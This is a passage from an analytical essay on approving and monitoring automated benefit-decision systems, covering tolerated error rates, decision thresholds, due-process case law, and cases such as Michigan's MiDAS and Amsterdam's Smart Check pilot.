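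They also asked for little testing against past results. They did not compare the new model's output with the old one's, because they assumed a more sophisticated model would be more accurate. The man who built the new model had never built a value-at-risk model before and had not received the help he asked for.

The task force later found a mistake in one formula. To measure how much a rate had moved, the spreadsheet should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates. It divided by their sum instead. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the two calculations would give:

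*intended: 10 ÷ 105 = 9.5%*

*actual: 10 ÷ 210 = 4.8%*

The mistake halved every movement, so the position looked much less volatile than it was. Recalculating a few rows by hand would have exposed the error. The 44% drop was another warning, but people under pressure to get below a limit had reason to welcome it as an improvement.

The bank withdrew the model in May and restated the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The model alone did not cause the loss. The Senate report counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the first four months of 2012, and managers let the trading continue through most of them. The bank's supervisor, the OCC, had received notice of the breach and the expected drop but did not ask why the number would fall so far.

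Ina Drew, who ran the office, left and gave up about two years' pay. The bank removed three people responsible for the London trading and halved Dimon's pay for the year. In September 2013 American and British regulators fined the bank about $920 million. US prosecutors charged two former employees with hiding losses but dropped the charges in 2017. No regulator publicly penalised an individual for approving the model.

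JPMorgan's validators had the expertise and formal independence needed for effective challenge, but they gave in to pressure from a powerful business unit with a deadline. A rule against approving a new model for a portfolio already over its limit would have removed much of that pressure. The bank could also have run the old and new models side by side for a few months and used the higher figure.

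### What a public agency can borrow

An agency could adopt most of the cycle with little change. If a validator had approved HMRC's Child Benefit exercise on the condition that it kept the payroll check used in the pilot, HMRC would have needed a new approval to drop the check. Someone would then have had to justify the change before HMRC stopped thousands of payments.

Feedback is harder to copy, because banks and agencies learn about different mistakes.

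| Mistake | At a bank | At a benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| The system wrongly says yes | The borrower defaults, and the bank sees the default and bears the loss | The public pays, and the agency may find out in a later check |
| The system wrongly says no | The bank loses a good customer and usually never finds out | The claimant loses income, and the agency may find out only if the claimant objects |

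Banks are good at measuring the mistakes that cost them money. They know much less about the people they wrongly refuse, because someone who never receives a loan can't show that they would have repaid it. Banks know no more than agencies do about wrongful refusals, so their methods are weakest on the type of mistake that matters most when an agency stops payments.

Suppose only 5% of the invented agency's 19,000 wrongly stopped claimants object, the same share as Cigna expected of its patients. The agency would learn of 950 mistakes among 28,000 stops. Someone monitoring the system would calculate an error rate of 3.4%, when the true rate is 68%. To get a reliable figure, the agency would have to investigate a sample of all stops, whether or not anyone had complained.

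The agency also has less reason than a bank to look for its model's errors. A bank loses its own money when its lending model fails, so its finance director has an interest in supporting the validators. If each stopped payment saves the agency £1,000 a year, the 18,050 wrongful stops that nobody contests would add about £18 million a year to the savings in its accounts, twice as much as the 9,000 justified ones.

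A public agency would also have to widen the cycle to cover rule-based software and add a lawyer to its validators. The American definition of a model excludes most of this software, for example a program that stops payment whenever a return journey is missing. The British approach suits government better, because SS1/23 asks banks to consider applying the relevant controls to complex rules that materially affect business decisions. The agency would need the lawyer because a bank can judge a model largely by whether its predictions come true, but a benefits system can predict well and still apply the law wrongly, as the Dutch student finance system did with travel expenses.

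A government agency could also make a named senior official responsible for all this, but the official would need a definite standard to meet. When a bank's model misses its target, staff can compare actual defaults with a threshold the bank set in advance, based partly on how much it can afford to lose. An agency's threshold has to reflect losses to claimants, who are not on the committee that sets it.

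## Choosing how many wrong decisions to accept

An official who authorises the invented agency's system allows about 20,000 wrong decisions a year, even if the approval form doesn't list them. If the official knows this and signs anyway, the share of decisions that are wrong is a tolerated error rate, meaning one that the approver knowingly accepts. If nobody has worked out the figure, just as many families lose their payments without anyone having decided that the system is worth that loss.

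The system decides 98% of claims correctly. An agency that paid every claim without checking would decide 99% correctly and wrongly pay 10,000 ineligible people. An approver who prefers the system must therefore believe that preventing a wrong payment matters more than avoiding a wrong stop.

### Why most stops are wrong

The hypothetical agency's system wrongly stops only 1.9% of eligible claims, yet 68% of its stops are wrong because so few claims are ineligible. The share of all claims that are ineligible is called the base rate. The table shows what happens when the base rate changes and the software stays the same.

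| Base rate | Payments rightly stopped | Payments wrongly stopped | Share of stops that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 19,000 | 68% |
| 5% | 45,000 | 18,200 | 29% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 17,300 | 16% |

An agency that first tries its system on claims it already suspects will get a better result than it would on all claims, as the software company did when it tested its tool on claims of which half were ineligible. If only 1% of claims are ineligible, the invented agency would have to cut its wrongful stops from 19,000 to 1,000, while still catching 9,000 ineligible claims, for nine in ten stops to be right. It could then wrongly stop only about one eligible claim in 1,000.

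### When to stop a payment

Suppose the software estimates the probability, *q*, that a claimant is ineligible. If the agency stops the payment, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *q*. If it pays, it makes a mistake with probability *q*. Multiplying each probability by the cost of the mistake, *C*, gives the expected cost of each choice:

*stopping: (1 − q) × C(wrong stop)*

*paying: q × C(wrong payment)*

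Stopping is the better choice when its expected cost is lower, which happens when:

*q > C(wrong stop) ÷ [C(wrong stop) + C(wrong payment)]*

If wrongly stopping a payment is as bad as wrongly making one, the agency should stop a payment only when the claimant is more likely than not to be ineligible. If a wrong stop is three times as bad, the threshold is a 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75%, probability that the claimant is ineligible.

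The next table assumes that 4,000 of the agency's 28,000 stops concern claims with a probability of about 95%, 5,000 concern claims at about 60%, and the other 19,000 claims at just under 12%. With these figures, the same software produces very different results at different thresholds.

| Threshold | The costs it implies | Payments stopped | Wrongly stopped | Wrongly paid | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
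| 10% | A wrong payment is nine times as bad | 28,000 | 19,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| 50% | Both mistakes are equally bad | 9,000 | 2,200 | 3,200 | 5,400 |
| 90% | A wrong stop is nine times as bad | 4,000 | 200 | 6,200 | 6,400 |

On these assumptions, the agency has been running its system at a threshold of about 10%, which treats one wrong payment as being as bad as nine families losing money they were entitled to. Few ministers would defend that ratio in public, but nobody had to because it was a setting in the software.

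The formula works only if the probabilities are accurate, meaning that about 60 of every 100 claimants with a score of 60% are ineligible. It also assumes that the agency must decide at once whether to stop paying, although it could write to the claimant first and keep paying in the meantime.

### Who sets the costs

Testing cannot establish how bad a wrong stop is compared with a wrong payment. In *How Much of What Quality?* (1980), Yale law professor Jerry Mashaw showed why money alone cannot settle it either. He studied US disability benefits, where an average claim was worth about $30,000 and cost less than $500 to decide. At those figures, making decisions 1% more accurate would be worth $300 a claim, enough to justify spending 60% more on administration.

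Mashaw then rejected his own calculation. A $30,000 benefit moves money from taxpayers to a claimant without changing the total. Parliaments create benefits because they think the money does more good in the claimant's hands. The harm from a wrong refusal therefore depends on how much the claimant needed the money, and wrongly refusing someone who is gravely ill is worse than wrongly refusing someone whose case could have gone either way. Mashaw found no convincing guidance in the disability statute or its regulations on which kind of error officials should prefer in doubtful cases.

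When the law doesn't specify how to weigh the two kinds of mistake, whoever configures the software decides. Many programs that sort cases into two groups use a threshold of 50% unless someone changes it. An engineer who leaves that setting alone has treated the two mistakes as equally bad, probably without thinking about it. An engineer told to "catch 90% of ineligible claims" has to lower the threshold until the system does so, however many eligible people it also stops. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) argued that programmers inevitably alter rules when they turn them into code, in ways that the public, elected officials and courts cannot review. A threshold is easier to disclose than most such changes because it is a single number. The approver can ask for it, along with a table like the one above, and sign off on a particular row.

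### Scattered errors and shared errors

A tolerated error rate also needs to cover how much the number of errors might vary. Suppose the agency makes *N* decisions, each with a probability *p* of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the variance of their total number, a standard measure of spread, is *Np*(1 − *p*). But one fault can cause many errors together. The correlation between errors, written *ρ*, is 0 if an error in one claim gives no information about any other claim, and 1 if the system gets every claim right or every claim wrong. Each pair of decisions then adds to the spread, and the variance becomes:

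*Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]*

With 1,000,000 decisions and a 2% error rate, the agency should expect 20,000 errors, however correlated the errors are. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is 140, so the total will nearly always fall between 19,700 and 20,300. If the correlation *ρ* between errors is only 0.01, the standard deviation is about 14,000.

A spread that wide could come from a system that makes about 15,300 errors in nine years out of ten and about 62,000 in the tenth, perhaps because a supplier changes its data. The long-run average is still 20,000 a year. An approver who saw results from one ordinary year would think the system better than average and have no warning of the bad year.

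Human errors tend to be more scattered. Suppose 167 officials decide the same claims with the same 2% error rate, and errors are correlated at 0.01 only within each official's caseload of about 6,000. The standard deviation of the number of errors is then about 1,100, because one official's bad habit affects only that official's claimants. In practice, officials share training and instructions, so some of their errors will coincide, and a misleading circular can do much the same damage as a faulty program.

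The one advantage of shared errors is that an agency can correct them together. Once someone discovers that the travel data omit journeys home through Dublin, the agency can search for every affected claimant and repay them all. Finding 20,000 unrelated mistakes takes far more work. But until someone discovers the shared fault, the system keeps repeating it. An approver should therefore state the error rate they expect and set a higher rate at which the agency must switch the system off.

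### What the law asks about error

American courts have long accepted that a fair procedure can produce wrong results. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of a man receiving disability benefits for chronic anxiety and a back condition. Officials decided from medical reports and his written answers that he was no longer disabled. He argued that constitutional due process entitled him to a hearing before they stopped his benefits. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court had required such a hearing for people on welfare.

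The Court weighed three factors: the person's interest in the benefit, the risk of wrongly taking it away under the existing procedure and the likely value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. It ruled against Eldridge, reasoning that disability benefits did not depend on financial need and that medical reports were more reliable than the disputed testimony common in welfare cases. He could have a hearing afterwards and receive back payments if he won, although the process took more than a year. The Court also noted that money spent on protecting undeserving claimants might reduce what was available for deserving ones.

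The Court in *Mathews* assessed the risk of error "as applied to the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". Someone approving a system has to assess error in the same way, and so has to decide which cases to count. The two sides cited reversal rates ranging from 3.3% overall to 58.6% of the decisions that claimants had appealed after reconsideration. The Court treated these figures as relevant but not decisive, partly because claimants could submit new evidence on appeal, so a reversal did not prove that the first decision had been wrong on the evidence then available.

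The invented agency could similarly report its error rate as 2% of all claims or 68% of stops. The second figure is the better guide because the *Mathews* test concerns wrongful deprivation. People whose payments continued were not deprived of anything, and including them makes the risk to everyone else look small.

The Court set no maximum error rate, and its test includes no method for comparing a family's hardship with an agency's budget. Justice Brennan, dissenting, thought the majority had underestimated the hardship. Eldridge had lost his home and furniture after the benefits stopped, and he, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed. Mashaw, in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, criticised the test for emphasising questions of technique over questions of value. The threshold formula has the same limitation, because an agency must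 set the costs itself before it can use the formula.

### Deciding a general question once

Officials can also settle part of a decision for everybody in advance. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler, Secretary of Health and Human Services v. Campbell* (1983) concerned Carmen Campbell, a former hotel maid with a back condition and high blood pressure. To receive disability benefits, she had to be unable to do any job that existed in significant numbers in the economy. Until 1978, officials usually relied on expert testimony about suitable jobs at each hearing, and critics complained that experts treated similar people differently. The government then published a grid that gave a fixed answer on whether suitable jobs existed for each combination of physical ability, age, education and work experience.

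An administrative law judge, who hears benefit appeals within the agency, found that Campbell was 52, had limited education and had done unskilled jobs, but could still do light work. The grid indicated that jobs existed for such a person, so he refused her claim. The Supreme Court upheld the use of the grid. It reasoned that officials had to use evidence about Campbell to decide what she could do, but the question of which jobs existed was the same for every claimant. The agency was handling about 2.3 million claims a year, and the Court saw no reason to argue about the job market at each hearing.

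This distinction is useful for approving software. An agency can test once whether travel records reliably show that people have returned home, but whether the woman from Belfast came home depends on the facts of her case. The American grid also had protections that many automated systems lack. The government had published it as a regulation after a public process, claimants could argue that it did not describe them, and a judge still had to establish the facts about each person.

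Those protections did not guarantee a good decision. Campbell later reapplied, and officials found her disabled from January 1981. Justice Brennan noted that the later decision took account of severe emotional problems that the first judge had not explored. The grid can be right about the job market and still give a wrong answer if someone enters an incomplete description of the claimant.

Mashaw viewed such grids more favourably than many lawyers did. He accepted that a claimant might win or lose because she was 45 instead of 44, or had finished ninth grade instead of eighth. But he argued that if officials could reasonably decide a borderline case either way, using a rule to decide all such cases the same way adds consistency without adding error. His argument does not extend to clear cases that a rule gets wrong, and a benefits agency that treats a missing flight record as proof of emigration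 will make many such errors.

### "I am owed the right decision"

The most serious objection to this arithmetic is that a statute entitling eligible families to a benefit entitles each of them, however accurate the system is on average. Telling a family that was wrongly refused that the system is right 98% of the time does not answer their complaint. Mashaw recognised the force of this objection. Halliday and Scott explain in *A Cultural Analysis of Administrative Justice* that his three models of a fair process include moral judgment, in which justice lies in the "promise of a full and equal opportunity to obtain one's entitlements", and professional treatment, in which an expert uses judgment to serve the client's needs.

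In his 1983 book *Bureaucratic Justice*, Mashaw argued for the third, bureaucratic rationality, in which an agency carries out the legislature's choices as accurately, consistently and cheaply as it can. Richard Greenberg, an administrative law judge, called the book "a paean to the unleashed bureaucracy" in *Mashaw, Bureaucratic Justice* (1984). He wanted proper hearings governed by published precedents, and thought Mashaw was ready to give up legal protections for the sake of consistent management.

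Defenders of system-level approval can reply that people make mistakes too. In Greenberg's own review, the share of cases in which individual judges reversed a refusal of disability benefits ranged from 10% to 90%, so a claimant's chances depended heavily on which judge they got. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* argues that American agencies have struggled to decide cases accurately enough even with court-like procedures. Reformers have recommended managing quality across the whole caseload since at least 1973, the date of *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims*, a report to ACUS, the federal body that advises on administrative procedure. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), Mashaw joined them soon after *Goldberg* because he thought fair hearings would not be enough to ensure accuracy.

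No human system is free of error, so it is unreasonable to demand that an automated system never err. But the comparison with human officials does not justify just any error rate. An agency that relies on it has to measure how often its officials were wrong on the same kind of claim, and few agencies know this. The agency also has to give each person a way to get a wrong decision corrected, because a claimant can more reasonably accept a risk of error if the error need not be permanent.

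The reply is weakest when the agency can predict who will bear the errors. If errors were random, every eligible claimant would face the same 1.9% risk, and each might accept it in return for a faster or cheaper service. But most claimants could face almost no risk while those who fly from Belfast and return through Dublin face a risk close to 100%, and the low average would do little for that group. An approver who knows about such a group and approves the system anyway has chosen to wrong particular people.

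### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to compare claimants' reports with other records, decide whether they had committed fraud, and impose penalties. According to Government Technology, it ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that it flagged 53,633 cases as fraud in that period. The state reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%. That rate applies only to the reviewed cases, and a claimant cleared of fraud might still have been overpaid because of an honest mistake.

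The reviewed cases contained only 1,462 correct findings. To justify that outcome in advance, an approver would have had to treat one missed fraud as at least as bad as 14 false accusations.

One claimant, Martin, fought her case for a year and a half, according to Northern Express. Her employer paid her every two weeks for a part-time job, so she reported half of each payment as her weekly income. Her employer reported what she actually earned each week. The figures did not match, and MiDAS classified the mismatch as fraud.

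The agency also reviewed about 28,000 fraud findings in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had examined 14,454 and reversed 6,872 of them, or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Many people were therefore wrongly accused even when staff were involved. The reversal rate was lower than for the fully automated findings, but the two sets of cases may have differed, so the comparison does not show how much the staff helped.

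In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged quarterly wages. Suppose a worker earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the remaining seven. Spread over 13 weeks, the wages come to $500 a week, and the worker appears to have hidden a job while claiming. Anyone who worked for only part of a quarter could be caught in the same way, which makes this a systematic error. (Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on averaged income too.)

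It is unclear whether anyone in Michigan had decided how many false accusations were acceptable. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS under Governor Rick Snyder, and Bridge Michigan reports that the system was designed to operate without human oversight. The error rates come from reviews that the state carried out after the harm was done. The agency has required trained staff to make fraud findings since August 2015, and formalised this in a 2017 court settlement. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million in August 2017.

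### Amsterdam's rejected pilot

Amsterdam tested its welfare software, Smart Check, in a limited pilot from April to July 2023 and then abandoned it. The software used 15 pieces of data about each application for social assistance to label it as worth investigating or not, and an employee checked each label. A wrong label could lead to a needless investigation, which is intrusive and may delay a payment, but the software could not refuse anyone. Because a wrong label does less harm than wrongly stopping a payment, the city could reasonably have accepted a lower threshold for labelling an application as worth investigating.

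The city had also consulted the people most likely to be affected. Its citizen council on work and income advised on the algorithm's design and use, according to Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024). When early tests showed bias, the city revised the model. An investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and Trouw, carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, reports that some biases remained in the live pilot, including one against women. The city concluded that the system was not fair and effective, and scrapped it.

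Before the pilot, the municipality announced that it would use the results to decide whether the new method was better for its citizens, so it was clear who would accept or reject the errors. It also considered more than the total number of errors. A system can make fewer mistakes than before and still make more of them in cases involving women, and an approver will see this only by asking for error rates for each group.

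### A tolerance written into law

In the United States, Congress has set an error tolerance for SNAP, the food benefit that states run with federal money. Reviewers check a sample of cases each year. A state's payment error rate is the money it overpaid plus the money it underpaid, as a share of all the benefits it issued. Reviewers ignore small errors. Congress set the cut-off at $37 a month for 2014 and linked it to food prices. From the 2028 fiscal year, under a budget law passed in July 2025, a state with an error rate of 6% or more must pay part of the cost of benefits. Its share starts at 5% and rises to 15% if the error rate reaches 10%.

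This is much more open than a threshold hidden in software. Voters know the number and who chose it, and states have a strong financial reason to stay below it. But the rate covers only households that receive benefits. Reviewers measure wrongful refusals and terminations separately, and those errors do not add to a state's bill. A state trying to stay below the 6% limit can therefore lower its error rate by demanding more paperwork and refusing doubtful claims. Mashaw warned in 1980 that checking awards more closely than denials would push officials towards refusing people, and that this was appropriate only if wrong awards were more common or more costly.

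If the invented agency used the same measure, and every claim were worth the same amount, its error rate would be about 0.1%. That rate would include the 1,000 ineligible claims the agency pays but not the 19,000 families whose payments it wrongly stops.

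## Checking the system after approval, and mixed designs

When an official at the invented agency accepts a 2% error rate, that figure applies only to one version of the software, one set of data, and the law at the time. All three can change while the approval stays on file.

| What changes | Example | What the agency should do |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The supplier releases a version that treats missing journeys differently | Test it on known cases before it decides any claims |
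| Data | A ferry company stops sending its passenger lists | Pause stops that depend on those records |
| Population | A local airport closes, so more families fly from across the border | Sample the affected families again |
| Law | Parliament lets claimants spend 12 weeks abroad instead of eight | Suspend stops for shorter absences until a lawyer has approved the new rule |
| Purpose | The housing office uses the scores to choose tenants for inspection | Treat it as a new system that needs its own approval |

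The approval can require staff to seek permission before they install a new version or share the scores. But the agency might not hear about changes at the ferry company or the airport. A weekly count of the payments the software proposes to stop can help detect such changes. The software stops about 540 payments in an average week, so if it proposes to stop 800, someone should find out why before the payments stop.

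Some systems change without anyone deciding they should. Engstrom and Ho (2020), who studied the use of AI in US federal agencies, point out that a model that learns from new cases may already differ at launch from the version the public commented on. Banks revalidate models whose results drift, and Canadian departments must reassess systems whose functions or scope change, but both duties depend on someone noticing the change. An approval should therefore also have an expiry date, after which the system cannot run until someone reapproves it.

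Minor changes need a lighter check. Finland's rules on deployment decisions (Finlands författningssamling, *Lag om ändring av lagen om informationshantering inom den offentliga förvaltningen*, 2023) require an authority to check after every change that the procedure still matches its documents, even if the change does not need a new decision. Under the EDPS checklist, an agency should also reconsider its human oversight after each update, because reviewers may have learned to look for faults that the new version no longer has.

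### Who can stop the system

Both the official who approved the system and whoever monitors its results should be able to stop it, since the official may hesitate if stopping it could look like admitting a mistake. The Finnish act does not expressly give this power to the person in charge of monitoring.

Staff should be able to stop the system easily, but restarting it should need new approval based on evidence that the fault is gone. The original approval should also specify that existing payments continue during a halt, because staff will hesitate to stop a system if families then go unpaid. At the invented agency, a week's halt would delay about 170 justified payment stops and prevent about 365 wrongful ones.

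### How many cases to test

Suppose an agency tests *n* randomly chosen claims. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors is:

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

If the error rate is 1%, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 299 claims is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. An agency that finds no errors in 299 claims can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that its error rate is below 1%. For other sample sizes, if no errors are found, the upper limit on the error rate at the same confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of claims.

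A test that finds no errors can still miss a serious fault. Suppose a fault affects one claim in 1,000, or 1,000 people a year at the invented agency. The chance that none of the 299 tested claims is affected is 0.999²⁹⁹, or about 74%.

| Claims tested without an error | Error rate supported at 95% confidence | Chance that a fault in one claim in 1,000 does not appear |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | Below 1% | 74% |
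| 1,000 | Below 0.3% | 37% |
| 2,995 | Below 0.1% | 5% |

Testing 2,995 claims at 15 minutes each takes about 750 hours, half of one reviewer's working year. That sample size also assumes that the testers recognise every error they see. If they caught only 44%, as the experts did with the teaching videos, the chance of missing the fault in a test of 299 claims would rise from 74% to 88%.

Sampling from the right group of cases can matter more than taking a larger sample. If all 1,000 people lose their payments, they make up 3.6% of the 28,000 stops. A random sample of 299 stops would include about 11 of them, and almost certainly at least one. Before launch, the agency can run the software on past claims and sample the stops it proposes.

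The agency can also sample a group it has reason to worry about. Suppose 2,000 claimants fly from Belfast and return through Dublin each year, and the system wrongly stops payments to half of them. A random sample of 299 claims would probably include none or one of these people. But if the agency picked five claims from this group, it would have a 97% chance of finding at least one wrongful stop.

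Samples of this kind overstate the overall error rate unless the agency weights each group's result by the group's share of all claims. If the agency took 300 claims from the Belfast group and 300 from everyone else, about 26% of the sample would be wrong. Weighting would bring the figure back to 2%.

It is difficult to know which groups to sample. An agency can identify some from front-line staff, claimants' organisations and past complaints, but a group that nobody has thought of will appear only in a random sample. The agency therefore needs both targeted and random samples.

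The United States samples denials of unemployment benefits in this way. *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B* describes three separate pools of denials in each state. Monetary denials concern past earnings, separation denials concern how the job ended, and nonseparation denials concern continuing conditions such as looking for work. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) reports that auditors examine at least 150 cases from each pool in each state every year. Finding no errors in 150 cases would be good evidence that the pool's error rate is below about 2%, so the audit can detect common faults in a small category but may miss rare ones.

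### What the unemployment audit found

The American auditors read the file, conduct new interviews and collect new facts, so they can catch mistakes that the file does not show. In 2023, they found that 11% of monetary denials, 11% of separation denials and 13% of nonseparation denials were improper, meaning that the worker met the requirement on which the state had based the denial.

Few of these workers had obtained a correction by the end of the audit. States had resolved 13% of the improper monetary denials, 10% of the nonseparation ones and 2% of the separation ones. A state that counted only its own corrections would have put the error rate for separation denials at about 0.2% instead of 11%. Some workers may have won a correction later, but the gap is large enough to matter.

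The audit covers denials in general, not just automated ones. An improper denial also isn't always the agency's fault. In 45% of the improper monetary denials, the agency had followed its procedure and could not have detected the error by doing so. An employer might have misreported wages, for example. In Georgia, wrong wage records accounted for 98% of the errors in monetary denials, which suggests that the state should correct those records before retraining its staff.

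Random audits can also expose skipped steps that claimants are unlikely to complain about because they don't know the steps exist. Many states must check a worker's more recent wages if their wages in the usual period do not qualify them. O'Rourke reports that only 39% of workers refused on monetary grounds in those states received that check.

Repeated audits also reveal trends. According to the US Department of Labor's *Building Resilience* (2025), the share of separation denials that were wrong rose from 7.6% in 2002 to 12.4% in 2022. A single test before launch could not have revealed such a change.

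### Why appeals undercount errors

Appeals cost an agency less than random audits because claimants choose the cases and supply much of the evidence. But the people who appeal are not a random sample. In 2024, patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of refusals to approve treatment in advance under Medicare Advantage, the private version of the US health programme for older and disabled people. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals they reconsidered.

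Multiplying the two percentages shows that appeals reversed about 9% of all refusals. Based on the appeals data alone, the error rate could be anywhere from about 9%, if every uncontested refusal was right, to about 98%, if every one was wrong. Even the lower limit is uncertain, because an insurer may reverse a refusal after receiving new evidence.

KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* reports that patients with health plans bought through public marketplaces in the US appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims, and that insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials. Appeals therefore reversed fewer than four denials in every 1,000. A manager can't treat this low rate as proof of accuracy, because it could equally mean that most patients gave up.

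Reversal rates also differ by type of insurance, from 43% in marketplace plans to 67% in Medicare Advantage in 2025, according to Becker's *Where prior authorization stands*. Insurers vary in which requests they refuse and which patients challenge the refusals, so a higher reversal rate does not necessarily mean that a larger share of an insurer's refusals were wrong.

Appeals are more useful for finding out what kind of mistake a system makes. Three letters about flights home through Dublin can reveal a fault that nobody thought to test for. But a successful appeal usually corrects only one case. Engstrom and Ho describe an Arkansas dispute over an algorithm that allocated hours of home care. A court did stop the state from using it, but because the state had not properly notified people of the change. The court did not have to decide whether the algorithm was accurate.

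Records of overrides cover people who never appeal, but only if an official saw their case. A rise in overrides could mean that the software has become worse or that a new manager has encouraged staff to disagree with it. For this reason, the EDPS checklist suggests recording how often reviewers disagree with each other. If two officials often decide the same case differently, their override rate is weak evidence about the software.

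### Prospective benchmarking

Engstrom and Ho propose "prospective benchmarking", a check that continues after launch. An agency that adopts an AI tool sets aside a random share of new cases for officials to decide without it. It then compares their decisions with those made using the tool. Random assignment lets the agency separate the tool's effect from other differences.

A comparison can mislead when branches choose whether to use the system. The US Social Security Administration tried using an algorithm to group similar disability cases, which judges' staff then received in batches. It compared branches that volunteered with branches that refused. If the volunteers made fewer errors, the reason might have been the algorithm or more enthusiastic managers.

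If the invented agency set aside 1% of claims for officials to decide, it would need about 1.7 reviewers to make 10,000 decisions a year at 15 minutes each. The software could also process these claims without showing officials the results. It would propose about 280 stops, 190 of them wrong. The sample would include about ten people affected by the one-in-1,000 fault.

The officials would make mistakes too, so a disagreement would not show who was right. If the officials and the software each got 2% of these claims wrong, they could disagree on up to 400. An investigator could phone the claimants and check other records, which would take up to 400 hours at an hour per claim. The investigator should also check some claims on which both agreed, because the same incomplete travel record could have misled both.

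The method can also help detect automation bias, which is likely if officials who see the software's recommendation approve many more wrongful stops than officials who don't. An agency that buys its software can use the method to hold the supplier to a measured standard without seeing the code. Officials also keep practising making decisions without help, which addresses the worry in Allegheny County that new staff would never learn to do so.

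Engstrom and Ho acknowledge several weaknesses. Officials who have used a tool for years may look only for the problems it flags, so they recommend including people who worked for a long time before it was introduced, though those people will eventually retire. Officials who fear for their jobs may work unusually hard to beat the software, while those who like it may copy what they expect it to decide. Having teams review the cases would make such behavior harder.

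A more basic objection is that if the software is better than officials, people in the set-aside group get worse decisions. This objection matters most once an agency has strong evidence that its software works, and the agency could then set aside a smaller share of cases. Before that, the agency does not know which group is worse off.

Engstrom and Ho leave open how large the share should be, how long the comparison should last and who should decide to withdraw a tool. They also doubt that agencies will run the comparison voluntarily, since agencies have little incentive to look for failures. Whoever approves the system could make the comparison a condition of approval and settle these questions at the start.

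### Automating only favourable decisions

Finnish Customs lets software make most of its decisions, but generally only those that grant what the customer asked for. In 2022 it made about 3.76 million decisions, 96% of them automatically. If it does not accept a declaration, it hears the customer's side and an official decides. It does not automate penalties.

Under that division, people would review only the roughly 160,000 decisions that software did not make. At 15 minutes each, this would take about 27 people working the invented agency's hours, compared with about 627 to review every decision.

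The two main exceptions are that software can refuse a request to cancel an import declaration before clearance, and that it can cancel a declaration when the customer has missed a deadline. A customer who missed the deadline cannot ask for a review but can submit a new declaration.

The main weakness of this design is that nobody contests a wrong approval. An importer who declares too low a value and pays too little tax has no reason to complain. Finnish Customs therefore sends officials some cases that software could decide, choosing these cases partly at random and partly by risk. The random checks are essential, because checks based on known risks may miss a new kind of fraud.

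Getting what they asked for can also harm customers. An importer who chooses the wrong product code may pay too much duty when the software accepts the declaration. Granting one person's request can also harm someone else. Finnish law addresses this problem in the Parliament of Finland's *Riksdagens svar RSv 303/2022 rd*, which waives the usual right to a review of an automated decision only if the decision grants the person's claim and the claim does not concern anyone else.

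Visa software at Canada's immigration department (IRCC) cannot refuse anyone, but the department fully automates some approvals. According to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, software following rules written by officers can make every approval decision for some types of application, including the final one. The department checks that the tools' results are consistent with those of full human review.

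New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that applicants who faced refusals or long delays often could not tell whether automated sorting had affected their case. Officers may also become suspicious of a file because the software did not approve it, even though the department expects to approve most such applications.

### Choosing which cases people review

At the invented agency, automating only payments would send the remaining 28,000 claims to officials, as would asking officials to approve every stop the software proposes. At 15 minutes per claim, either design needs about five reviewers. When only payments are automated, the official receives an undecided claim and has to find grounds for stopping it, rather than receiving a proposed stop and having to find grounds for objecting. This should reduce the influence of the software's recommendation, provided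 officials do not treat every claim they receive as a proposed stop.

| Design | Claims officials see | Reviewers needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software can only pay | 28,000 | 5 | Nobody contests wrong payments |
| Officials review every proposed stop | 28,000 | 5 | Officials see only flagged claims |
| Officials review uncertain claims | 5,000 | 1 | Confident mistakes get no review |
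| Officials review on request | 1,400, if 5% of people ask | Under 1 | Many people with good objections never ask |

Officials who see only flagged claims may forget what an ordinary claim looks like. A missing return journey seems more suspicious to someone who never sees eligible families with the same gap in their records. The agency could mix in one randomly chosen paid claim for every four proposed stops, without marking which is which. This would take just over one extra reviewer and also uncover a few wrong payments.

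An agency can focus officials' time on the claims whose eligibility is least certain. In the earlier threshold example, the software could stop the 4,000 claims with a 95% probability of being ineligible, pay those at just under 12%, and send officials the 5,000 at 60%. If its probabilities were accurate, it would wrongly stop only 200 payments without review. But a fault in the data can give a claim a misleadingly high or low probability, and no official would then look at it. The agency should therefore also review a random sample of the claims the software decides alone. In the EU, it would need a legal basis for stopping payments without human involvement.

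Review on request costs the least and works well for small errors that the affected person can easily spot, such as a misspelt name. When a decision would stop someone's benefit, the agency should at least keep paying until the time to object has passed and any review is complete.

In every mixed design, someone has to decide which claims reach a person. If a manager raises the threshold for human review from 60% to 70% to clear a backlog, people may no longer review the 5,000 uncertain claims, even though neither the software nor the law has changed. The original approval should cover the rule that sorts the claims, and changing that rule should require a new approval.

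## Who answered for Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

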